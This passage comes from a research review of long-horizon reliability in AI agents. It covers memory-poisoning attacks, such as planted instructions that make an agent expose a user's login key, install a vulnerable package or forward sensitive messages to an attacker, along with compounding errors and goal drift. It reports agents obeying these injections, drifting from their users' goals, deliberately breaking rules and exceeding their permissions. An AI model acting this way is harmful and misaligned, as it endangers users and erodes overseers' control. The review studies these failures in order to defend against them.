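When the memory already held about 48 ordinary conversations, the attack affected a smaller share of later tasks in every system, between 0% and 5.3%. The planted text was then one of many more entries the system could retrieve. In Letta, the share of later tasks that retrieved any of it fell from 56% to 8%, and the attack never succeeded.

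But small risks add up over many tasks. In a system called Memora, the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 5.3% of later tasks, yet it did so at least once in 45.2% of task sequences, which had about 21 later tasks on average. If the risks had been independent, that share would have been roughly two thirds, so the successes were partly concentrated in certain sequences.

A determined attacker can overcome dilution, at least with some kinds of memory. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested an email assistant with one planted email, which an automated attacker had tailored to the assistant's memory system. The email contained an instruction that stayed dormant until the user brought up a sensitive subject such as taxes or health, then made the assistant send the user's message to the attacker. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still worked in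 up to 85% of cases against GPT-5-mini and 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the memory system. Das and colleagues note that security researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind on the deployed versions of ChatGPT and Gemini.

Agents perform better on long tasks when they save and retrieve information freely, but according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), this also gives attackers more opportunities to poison the agents' memory.

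### When the agent notices but leaves the instruction in place

For their main experiment, Gadgil and colleagues put hostile instructions directly into the memory files of Claude Code and Codex. One told the agent to add code that exposes the user's private login key, another to install an outdated software package with known security flaws, and a third to recommend a particular credit card. Each trial had three sessions. The first and third involved tasks that could trigger the attack, and the second involved an unrelated task. The table shows the success rates in the first and third sessions, from ten trials each, and how often the instruction was still in memory at the end.

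| Model | Expose the key | Install the package | Recommend the card | Instruction still in memory (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60%, then 100% | 80%, then 10% | 10%, then 0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0%, then 0% | 70%, then 90% | 0%, then 0% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 40%, then 20% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, then 0% | 80%, then 10% | 100%, then 90% | 73.3% |

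Haiku's rise from 60% to 100% seems to show a false premise becoming established. In the first session it wrote the hostile code into a project file, and in the third it found that code and treated it as normal practice. But with ten trials the rise could be chance (p ≈ 0.09), and a separate set of trials had a first-session rate of 80%. A falling rate can also be misleading. The package was already there by the third session, so Haiku and GPT-5.5 seldom installed it then.

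Models that resisted an injected instruction did not always remove it. Opus never recommended the credit card. It identified the instruction as a probable injection and offered to delete it, but usually waited for the user's answer, so the instruction remained in nine trials out of ten. Waiting protects the user's files from unwanted edits, but it leaves the instruction for the next session, which may run on a cheaper and less resistant model. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but in one case it copied the instruction to do so into the most trusted file in the workspace.

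The order of attacks also mattered. Opus installed the package in 70% of trials when that attack came first, but in none when the instruction to expose the key came before it. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the more obvious attack may have made the model suspicious of the next one. An attacker with many chances to plant text can therefore also spoil a later attempt by making an obvious one first.

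## How an agent's own errors build on each other

An agent's context can contain false statements that no attacker planted. On a long task, the agent may misread a price or lose count of the quotes it has checked, and the mistake stays in its history, where later steps can build on it. Experiments show that a model's own errors can make further errors more likely, mainly in models that answer without reasoning first. Nobody seems to have tested whether such errors also make an agent more likely to obey an injection.

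### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any wrong step ruins the task. It then completes H steps with probability p^H, just as an agent gets through n readings safely with probability (1 − qs)^n. Its 50% horizon is the number of steps at which this probability falls to one half:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

The horizon is 69 steps for an agent that is right 99% of the time and 693 steps for one that is right 99.9% of the time. A gain of less than one percentage point per step can therefore let an agent complete tasks ten times as long, which is the main point that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws from the formula. The first agent would complete the fifty-step supplier task 61% of the time, and the second would complete it 95% of the time. A manager who wanted a 90% chance of success could trust the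 first agent with only about ten steps.

The formula assumes that p stays constant, that steps are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. The last assumption is roughly right for small models. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that agents running on Qwen3-8B later corrected only 19% of the steps they got wrong. The other two assumptions are harder to check.

### Whether agents have a half-life

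In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same model to METR's time horizons, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. Ord suggested that agents have a roughly constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute doesn't depend on how far the agent has got. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.

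Ord gave up the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter k for how the hazard changes over time:

P(success) = exp(−(t/c)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and c sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the agent with the one-hour horizon would complete 35% of two-hour tasks instead of 25%.

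But a curve like this compares different tasks, so it can't show what happens within one, as Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the tasks of every length are hard, with a 50% risk of failure per hour, and half are easy, with a 5% risk. The agent completes 72.5% of one-hour tasks, 57.6% of two-hour tasks and 49.1% of three-hour tasks. Its failure rate seems to fall from 27.5% in the first hour to 14.8% in the third, although the risk never changes within any task. The rate seems to fall because easy tasks make up a larger share of the agent's successes as tasks get longer.

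Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these cases. If the hazard is constant within each task, an agent should succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in one attempt at a two-hour task. Zhao found that the five strongest models in METR's first public data release all succeeded in both short attempts more often than that, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task. In the second release, the result depended on the source of the human completion times, and it was no longer clear for any model when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. No model in either release had a clearly falling hazard.

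If errors lead to more errors, we would expect the hazard to rise. But Zhao points out that the hazard would also rise if a task's difficulty for an agent grew faster than the time a person needs for it, and METR's data can't separate the two explanations.

Comparisons of short and long tasks give mixed results too. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks four times as long, below the 33% expected if steps were independent. Yet the average for all ten models tested fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while a single agent that started at that average would fall to about 34% if steps were independent. Experiments that change only the errors in a model's history provide better evidence.

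### When a model sees its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so that failures must come from execution. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in it. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors.

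A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. This kept one early mistake from lowering the score for every later turn. Accuracy still fell over successive turns, so the models were making new mistakes more and more often.

Either the longer context or the model's earlier mistakes could cause the drop in accuracy. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every past answer was correct, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

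Larger size reduced the effect of a long history but not the effect of errors in it. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as it filled with mistakes. One possible reason is that language models learn to continue the pattern of a text, so they benefit from good examples in a prompt but are also more likely to make mistakes after a history of bad answers.

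Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning didn't refer to their earlier totals, so they may have avoided the errors by working from the original words. Reinforcement learning may also have made them less inclined to continue a pattern. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step didn't have the same benefit.

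Most leading models now reason before they act, so this kind of self-conditioning may be less common than it was in 2025. But a purchasing agent can't always start over, because while it can reread a price list, it can't unsend an email or take back an order.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from more realistic tests and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). In many of these cases the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. The figures are rough because deciding whether a step in such a task was wrong often takes judgment.

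### Why asking the model to check itself did not fix the problem

To test whether models could correct their own mistakes, Sinha and colleagues told them to check their previous total at each turn, and recalculate the whole sum if necessary, before processing the next word. Gemma 3 models became more accurate in the early turns. But the checks took up so much text that the models ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply than without the checks. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors in the check itself. They also had less to gain, since they didn't self-condition. Shortening the visible history worked better on this task (see "Limiting what untrusted text can accumulate and control").

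Models can also be worse at noticing an error when it is their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models respond to the same mistake in their own output and in text supplied to them. On average, 14 open non-reasoning models missed 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to correct. Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced this rate by 89%, so the models often had the ability to correct themselves but didn't use it.

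Agents also often ignore evidence against their errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, nearly all on research questions. In the median run, the error that led to failure came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the history contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice their errors and recover.

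### How inserted text can break a running count

Keeping a running total requires processing the current item and carrying a value forward from the last step. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured these two tasks separately. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, received 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code in capital letters and add two numbers. In one version of the test, a block of irrelevant text came before every record. The table shows the results of 20 runs of each version.

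| Result | No inserted text | Irrelevant text before each record |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a counting error | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Answers with the wrong count | 0% | 63% |
| Answers with the wrong code or sum | 0.77% | 0.58% |

The inserted text ruined the count but had no clear effect on the work within each step. The small drop in wrong codes and sums could be due to chance. A second machine gave nearly equal rates for the two versions, but its results don't rule out an increase of about 60%.

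The total length of the context is unlikely to explain the counting errors. The inserted blocks didn't stay in the history, and at step 100 they made the prompt only 14% longer. Without them, the model counted correctly through step 400, when its context was much longer. Even useful text caused errors. A list of the codes that had already appeared helped the model recognize repeated records, but it also made the model lose count in all 20 runs.

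Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own answers, at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still off by 10 up to 20 steps later. This differs from self-conditioning because the model kept adding one correctly at each step, and Sinha and colleagues would have scored those steps as correct.

When a line with the true count came before each later record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in every run. The same line also kept irrelevant text from making the model lose count. Over 200 steps, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs with irrelevant text alone, in none when the true count followed that text, and in 19 when neutral filler of the same length replaced the true count. Giving the true count only once, after the first error, was unreliable. Of the 15 runs corrected this way, 8 recovered for at least five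 steps, but 4 of those later went wrong again.

An agent could use this remedy only if its scaffold kept the true value outside the model. That is easy for a count of pages but much harder for a judgment such as which supplier is best so far. The experiment used one small model without reasoning, so it doesn't show that current agents lose count this easily.

### False records of the agent's own actions

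Stronger models also do worse when their history misstates what they have done. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped an agent just after it had changed a database in a set of simulated everyday apps. They varied whether the change had taken effect and whether the history reported success or failure, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 try to finish the task. The table shows how often the models completed it.

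| What really happened | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change took effect | 49% | 38% |
| The change did not take effect | 28% | 45% |

A false report of success reduced performance by 17 percentage points, and a false report of failure reduced it by 11. In the supplier task, an agent that wrongly believes it has asked a seller for a quote may wait for a reply that never comes.

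Deleting the error from the history isn't safe either. In a second test, Pakhomov and colleagues changed what the history showed after an agent had entered a wrong value. The models got 66% of the next few values right when a note pointed out the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% when the note was neutral. When the history instead showed that the agent had entered the right value all along, the rate fell from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in place and nothing in the history revealed it. A compaction summary that leaves out a mistake could cause similar harm.

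Even a correct action can lead to a wrong one. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models lists of requests with a rule to follow, such as never deleting a file under a legal hold. In one version, the agent first came across a file whose hold had been lifted, so deleting it was correct. In the other, it first came across an ordinary file. Both versions later included an item that was still restricted. Across three kinds of task, Nemotron 3.5 wrongly acted on that item in 5% of runs after an ordinary item and 53% after a lifted restriction. The rates were 0.5% and 23% for Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0% and 1% for Qwen3.8-27B.

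When Tian and colleagues edited the history to show the agent skipping the earlier item, the agent became more likely to skip the restricted one too. The models seemed to copy their previous decision without checking whether it still applied. Most of these tests had reasoning turned off, but four models showed the same tendency in a customer-service test with reasoning on. If the manager lets the agent order from one seller without asking, the agent might take this as permission to do the same with the next seller.

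### Whether errors make an agent easier to manipulate

An agent's own mistake can mislead its later steps just as an attacker's false statement can. If the agent misreads a price, its ranking of suppliers is distorted as it would be if the seller had listed a false price. A model's tendency to overlook its own errors may also help an attacker, since the agent might question a claim on a seller's page but accept it once it is in the agent's own notes. An attacker might also disrupt a running tally with irrelevant text that contains no instructions.

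An agent's own mistakes don't favor anyone in particular, whereas an attacker chooses what the false statement is and whom it benefits. Error rates also don't measure how often a model follows an attacker's instructions, since a model can add two numbers wrongly without following anyone's instruction. In AgentDyn, as tasks grew beyond about six steps, GPT-4o failed more of them, but attacks succeeded less often.

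*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether an agent's errors build on each other. It gave 17 models a log of three harmful actions, such as buying a leaked exam paper and using it to study, and asked them to choose the next action. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful action, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 76% of the time. When the prompt also told them to stay consistent with the history, the rates were 91%, 96% and 100%, respectively. With the same instruction and a harmless history, no model chose a harmful action more than 8% of the time.

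A bad history can therefore make an instruction much more dangerous. But the instruction in this test was in the system prompt, which models should trust more than a web page, and the models had reasoning turned off where possible. The past actions were also deliberate misconduct, not mistakes such as a misread price. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) tested both recovery from planted tool errors and resistance to attacks in tool results, but in separate experiments.

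No published study appears to have tested whether an agent's own errors change how often it obeys an injection. To test this directly, researchers could run the same task with two versions of the history, one correct and one containing a mistake by the agent, then have the agent read the same injection in each and compare the conditional attack success rates. They would also need to record failed attempts to obey, so that an agent too confused to carry out the attack isn't counted as resistant.

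A rough calculation shows how much the result could matter for long tasks. Suppose an agent reads one page at each step, gets 99% of steps right and never corrects a mistake. About 21% of the pages it reads in a 50-step task come after its first error, compared with about 80% in a 500-step task. If having made an error doubled the agent's susceptibility to manipulation, errors would raise its average susceptibility by about 21% in the shorter task and 80% in the longer one.

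## How an agent drifts from its goal

Goal drift is when an agent ends up working toward something its user never asked for, even though it may have gotten every step right. For example, the manager wants the cheapest boxes that can arrive within two weeks, but by the thirtieth page, the purchasing agent might have read so much about recycled cardboard that it starts to rank sellers by how green they are. This can happen without the agent misreading anything or any page telling it to change the ranking. In the best-known test of goal drift, models from 2024 drifted more after they had spent longer on a different goal. Newer models mostly keep to their goal, unless they take over from an agent that has already drifted.

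### What counts as drift

An agent can change its plan without drifting, as long as the new plan still serves the goal. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sets out to fix a login bug. Updating a related security library as well would refine the task, but moving on to speed up unrelated database queries would be drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. For example, a purchasing agent might read reviews to judge a seller and keep reading long after it knows enough to order.

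*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) finds where drift begins by comparing an agent's run with the acceptable ways of doing the task. Drift starts at the first step from which the run no longer matches any of them. The agent may still do something useful later, so one sensible action doesn't show that it has recovered.

This definition describes behavior, whatever its cause, so it also covers an agent that follows instructions planted by an attacker. If testers remove those instructions, the agent should stay on course, whereas no single instruction explains drift. The two cases can overlap, since an attacker can also cause drift with many small nudges.

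An agent that makes an error is still pursuing the right goal, but its actions may not show this. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row and a rule to write test passwords directly into the code. GPT-5-mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the rule more often in later requests, even when the code contained no arguments against it. But a second model that looked for deliberate violations did not confirm the pattern, so the agents may have broken the rule by mistake.

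### A stock-trading test

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set one goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent received a budget, read the news, and bought or sold stocks. Clean companies grew more slowly than polluting ones, so the agent could not pursue both goals at once.

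The agents also read texts that favored the other goal. An agent with the emissions goal might see news of rival funds earning more, or an email from a pension fund that needed higher returns to pay its members. Some messages distracted the agent with unrelated technical questions. Once the agent had begun to drift, it also saw news articles praising its new strategy. None of these texts told the agent to change its goal. The texts worked best when they presented the change as a way to help someone, such as pensioners.

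The score compares each test run with a baseline run that has no such pressure:

drift through action = share of the budget invested in line with the goal in the baseline run − the same share in the test run

If the agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, the score is 0.2. Subtracting the baseline removes mistakes the agent would have made anyway. But negative differences count as zero, which inflates small scores. An agent that does 0.1 better than the baseline in one run and 0.1 worse in another gets an average score of 0.05, although its average drift is zero.

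When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini ended between 0.5 and 0.6. A firmer prompt, which told the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal", nearly eliminated the drift.

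The high scores may overstate the effect of the pressure, because all the baseline runs used the firmer prompt. An agent with the simple prompt might have bought some clean stocks even if nobody had complained about pollution, and those purchases would raise its drift score.

### Drift after a long detour

In another version of the test, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal first. Its real goal was to cut emissions, but the prompt told it to maximize profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch and sell the polluting stocks. The first phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps (roughly 2,900 to 91,000 tokens). Arike and colleagues then scored the next ten steps. They also measured drift through inaction, the extra share of the portfolio still in polluting stocks at the end, compared with the baseline run.

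Drift increased with the length of the first phase, but the amount varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, or about 15,000 tokens, even without outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and showed only slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions. All 20 runs for a given model and length continued from the same recorded first phase, so an unusual first phase could have affected all of them.

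The agents generally drifted more through inaction than through action. They bought the right new stocks more reliably than they sold the wrong old ones. In the supplier task, an agent might similarly apply the two-week limit to each new seller but keep a slower one that was already on its shortlist.

Forgetting doesn't fully explain the drift. In one run, after a 64-step first phase, Claude 3.5 Haiku described both phases correctly but then reported that it was choosing stocks solely for their growth.

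Arike and colleagues changed the history in several ways to find out what was causing the drift:

- **Same length, no content.** They replaced the first phase with a single message that repeated one token until it was as long as the original. Drift was much lower for all models, apart from Haiku's drift through inaction. Distance from the system prompt therefore explains little of the effect.
- **Same portfolio, no history.** They emptied the context but left the agent's stocks in place. Drift no longer rose with the length of the first phase, so a more complicated portfolio was not the cause.
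- **Nonsense in place of past actions.** They kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's actions and tool results with random strings. Drift scores rose as the history got longer.

The nonsense test is Arike and colleagues' main evidence that agents drift because they copy the pattern of their past behavior. Such copying would resemble self-conditioning, except that the earlier actions were correct when the agent took them. But an agent that copies nonsense can't use its trading tools, so it gets a high drift score without pursuing any other goal. The nonsense test's results are also only weakly linked to the original results. Only one of the six correlations that Arike and colleagues could calculate between the two tests, each from five phase lengths, is statistically significant.

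In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each continued from the other's history. GPT-4o-mini drifted less than it did when continuing from its own history, and Sonnet drifted through action for the first time. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but a later study found much clearer effects.

### Drift that passes from one agent to another

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with GPT-4o-mini and seven newer model versions. Over 30 steps of pressure to give up the profit goal, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models showed essentially no drift. All the models had a firm prompt, which had also kept the 2024 models close to their goal, so part of the improvement over the earlier scores comes from the prompt.

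The newer models did worse when they were given a bad history. In one test, GPT-4o-mini drifted for 30 steps, and another model then took over for ten steps under the same kind of pressure. In two others, GPT-4o-mini had the opposite goal for 16 or 32 steps, then worked for ten more steps in which it should have switched goals, before the new model took over. In a fourth test, the model continued from its own history, and after 15 steps the testers rewrote the goal in the system prompt without announcing the change.

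The table shows which models consistently returned to the right goal, or in the last column, adopted the new one.

| Model | Takeover after pressure | Takeover, 16-step first phase | Takeover, 32-step first phase | Own history, new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No | Yes |
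| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3 235B | No | No | No | No |

An agent that fails to keep to its goal can do anything from drifting slightly to carrying on in the wrong direction. After the 32-step phase, most models identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but did not sell the old stocks. In one run, Qwen3 235B called two holdings prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell.

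Uncertainty about the instructions may explain some of this. Menon and colleagues had added a sentence to the prompt clarifying that the budget included money already invested. Without that sentence, GPT-5-mini no longer kept consistently to the goal in the takeover after pressure.

The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered. After a takeover under pressure, only Qwen3 235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues suggest that the right action is clearer when sorting a queue than when managing a portfolio.

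Inherited drift is a particular problem when a weaker model does the reading and a stronger one makes the decision. In the trading test, models that ignored the pressure when they faced it from the start gave in after seeing a weaker model give in. In the supplier task, a weaker model might read forty pages and come to favor premium boxes, and a stronger model might then order them, even though reading the pages itself would not have changed its choice. An attacker would only need to influence the weakest agent in the chain, and a test of the strongest agent alone would miss the problem. However, the models that took over in these experiments saw the whole earlier run, and a handoff through a short report could work differently.

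Resistance to conflicting instructions did not predict resistance to drift. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3 235B did so next most often, yet it drifted in every takeover test. Although the conflicting instruction came from the user rather than a web page, the result fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that a model can resist injected tasks and still give way to small nudges.

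### Whether drift levels off

It would be easy to conclude that drift keeps growing for as long as an agent works. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a stable level instead. Their model describes how drift D changes from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is the systematic change, which can depend on how far the model has already drifted, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of any reminders. Without reminders, their result is that

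|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t · |D(0) − D*| + ε/(1 − λ)

where D* is the stable level, ε is the largest possible random change, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The gap between the current drift and D* shrinks by the factor λ at each turn, until only the random variation is left.

The result requires that the random variation stay within a limit and that g pull drift back toward D*. Dongre and colleagues describe the second condition as g being monotone, meaning that it only rises or only falls as D grows. Being monotone is not enough, because g(D) = 0.1D is monotone and makes drift grow by 10% every turn. The guarantee of a stable level comes from λ being below 1, which amounts to assuming that something corrects the drift.

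A simpler version shows how this works:

d(t+1) = (1 − a) · d(t) + b

At each step, the agent corrects a fraction a of its existing drift d and adds an amount b of new drift. Drift stops changing when the correction equals the new drift, so a · d = b and the stable level is b/a. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, drift settles at 0.25. Starting from zero, it is 0.05 after one step, 0.17 after five and 0.22 after ten. After twenty steps it is so close to 0.25 that a longer task adds almost nothing. Without correction, drift would reach 1, a complete departure from the goal, at step twenty.

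A stable level can still be high. If a long context halved the correction rate to 0.1, the level would double to 0.5. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026) derives the same kind of ratio for errors that build up in the memory of a group of agents. If the analysis has only a minimum correction rate and a maximum for new errors, the ratio is an upper limit, not a prediction.

### What the evidence for a stable level shows

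Dongre and colleagues measured drift by using KL divergence to compare the probabilities that a small open model and GPT-4.1 give to each possible next token. In one task, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules while the user asked for conflicting changes, such as a more conversational tone. In another, they played customers of an online shop or an airline for about ten turns. The divergence went up and down but did not rise steadily.

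This divergence measures how much a model differs from GPT-4.1, not how far it has departed from its goal. A model that follows every rule in its own style can diverge widely from GPT-4.1 as early as the first turn. The reference is also unclear, because the text gives GPT-4.1's divergence from itself as below 0.05, while the fitted stable level for the same model is 1.8.

The fits give little support for a correcting force. Dongre and colleagues plotted the change in divergence against its current level and found slopes of −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B. In the simpler version, a slope of −1 means a = 1, so nothing carries over from one turn to the next. Random variation around a fixed average would produce the same slope, even with no drift to correct. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.4, which would imply growing swings instead of a stable level. Eight turns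 also provide only seven changes to fit.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) provides better evidence for leveling off. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use, after a series of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The earlier answers shifted the next one by about five percentage points on average, and the shift was the same after 5 turns as after 50. But a yes-or-no judgment is much simpler than pursuing a goal with tools.

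The trading and coding results show a different pattern.

| Study | Task | Length | Source of pressure | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dongre and colleagues | Rewriting text, playing customers | 8 to 10 turns | Conflicting requests in the rewriting task | No steady rise |
| Temkit | Yes-or-no judgments | 5 to 50 turns | One-sided earlier answers | Same shift at every length |
| Arike and colleagues | Trading after a detour | 12 to 74 steps | Opposite goal first, sometimes with nudges | More drift after longer detours |
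| Menon and colleagues | Trading after a takeover | 16- or 32-step first phase | A weaker model's history | More drift after 32 steps in most models |
| Saebo and colleagues | Coding | 12 requests | Comments in the code | Violations often rose under pressure |

The steepest rise was in the coding test. Saebo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to skip a security check for speed, while comments in the code argued for keeping it. Its deliberate violations of the instruction rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth request. The other two models rarely violated it. The comments also accumulated as the agent worked, so the test can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more pressure.

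These results are compatible with the recurrence, because a longer detour adds examples of the wrong behavior as well as time, and those examples could increase b or reduce a. But the results make it unlikely that a and b stay fixed throughout a long task. The drift also varies by model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted even after tens of thousands of tokens.

These studies also lack a common scale for pressure. In the published version of the trading study, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues say they did not vary the intensity of the nudges because they had no simple, objective way to measure it. For the purchasing agent, forty pages that all push in one direction would probably cause more drift than forty that push in different directions, but none of these experiments tests this directly.

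### Abandoning a plan and acting on the wrong object

A single drift score can also hide which kind of failure occurred. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the agent abandons its plan, from binding drift, in which it follows the plan but acts on the wrong object. For example, a purchasing agent shows commitment drift if it stops checking delivery times as planned, and binding drift if it checks them but then orders from the wrong seller. Saving the plan outside the model might prevent the first failure, but the second requires checking which seller the order is for.

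Arjmandi built an agent for interactive puzzle games with a separate aid against each failure. One was a program that stored the plan and carried it out, and the other kept reminding the model which objects each goal referred to. The table shows the results in one game with each aid on or off, with three runs for each of the first three combinations.

| Aids in use | Plan abandoned | Wrong object |
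|---|---|---|
| Both | 0% | 0% |
| Stored plan only | 0% | 0% |
| Object reminders only | 100% | 0% |
| Neither | Not measurable | Not measurable |

The jump from 0% to 100% is less informative than it looks. When an agent had no stored plan, a program worked out in the background what the plan would have been, and the agent was scored as abandoning that plan even though it had never seen it. One of the three runs in that row also produced no score.

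Wrong-object errors also had little chance to appear, because ordinary code determined which object each action hit and caught mismatches. An earlier bug in that code had assigned 96 clicks to the wrong object in a single run, which looked like drift until Arjmandi found the bug. The distinction between the two failures is useful, but these results don't show how often either occurs in ordinary agents.

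The agents also completed no levels in any of the 52 runs, with or without the aids. As with attack success rates, a low drift score can mean that the agent is bad at its task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found this pattern in a test of whether agents stay within their permissions. Llama models completed 27% to 63% of their tasks and overstepped their permissions less than 18% of the time. Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed at least 90% but overstepped 43% to 61% of the time, even though they could have completed the tasks within their permissions.

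## Whether reminding the agent of the user's goal helps

If an agent loses track of the user's request among forty pages of other text, the simplest remedy is to show it the request again. In tests, these reminders made it considerably harder for an attacker to shift an agent's aim gradually, but they helped much less against injected tasks. Adding a second model to watch and correct the agent costs more and can improve ordinary work, but the studies of such supervisors did not include attackers.

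### Types of reminder

| Type | What it adds to the context | Failure it should repair |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request | The user's own words, after every turn or every few turns | The request loses influence as the context grows |
| Written plan | A list of steps that stays in view or that the agent rereads | The agent loses track of what comes next |
| Message triggered by an event | A short fixed text, for example when a tool fails | The agent skips a step or stops too early |
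| Second model | A note written after reading the agent's recent steps | The agent pursues a side issue, repeats a failed action or is about to break a rule |

In the supplier task, the scaffold could repeat the manager's three-sentence request after every web page. This puts the request near the end of the context, where models often give text more weight, and the request remains after compaction as long as the scaffold keeps the original. At 60 tokens each, fifty copies would add only 3,000 tokens to a context that holds 80,000 tokens of web pages. Fifty copies of a 2,000-token request would add 100,000 tokens, unless the scaffold deleted the old copies.

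Reminders can lose their effect when there are too many. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a scaffold that reminds the agent of unfinished to-do items at most twice, and sends some other reminders only once per run.

### Reminders when nobody is attacking

Dongre and colleagues also tested reminders on the models that played customers, restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. The table shows how far the models' word choices diverged from GPT-4.1's, and another model's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well their replies fit the customer's goal and character.

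| Model | Divergence without and with reminders | Judge's score without and with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83, 5.39 (−7%) | 2.84, 3.30 (+16%) |
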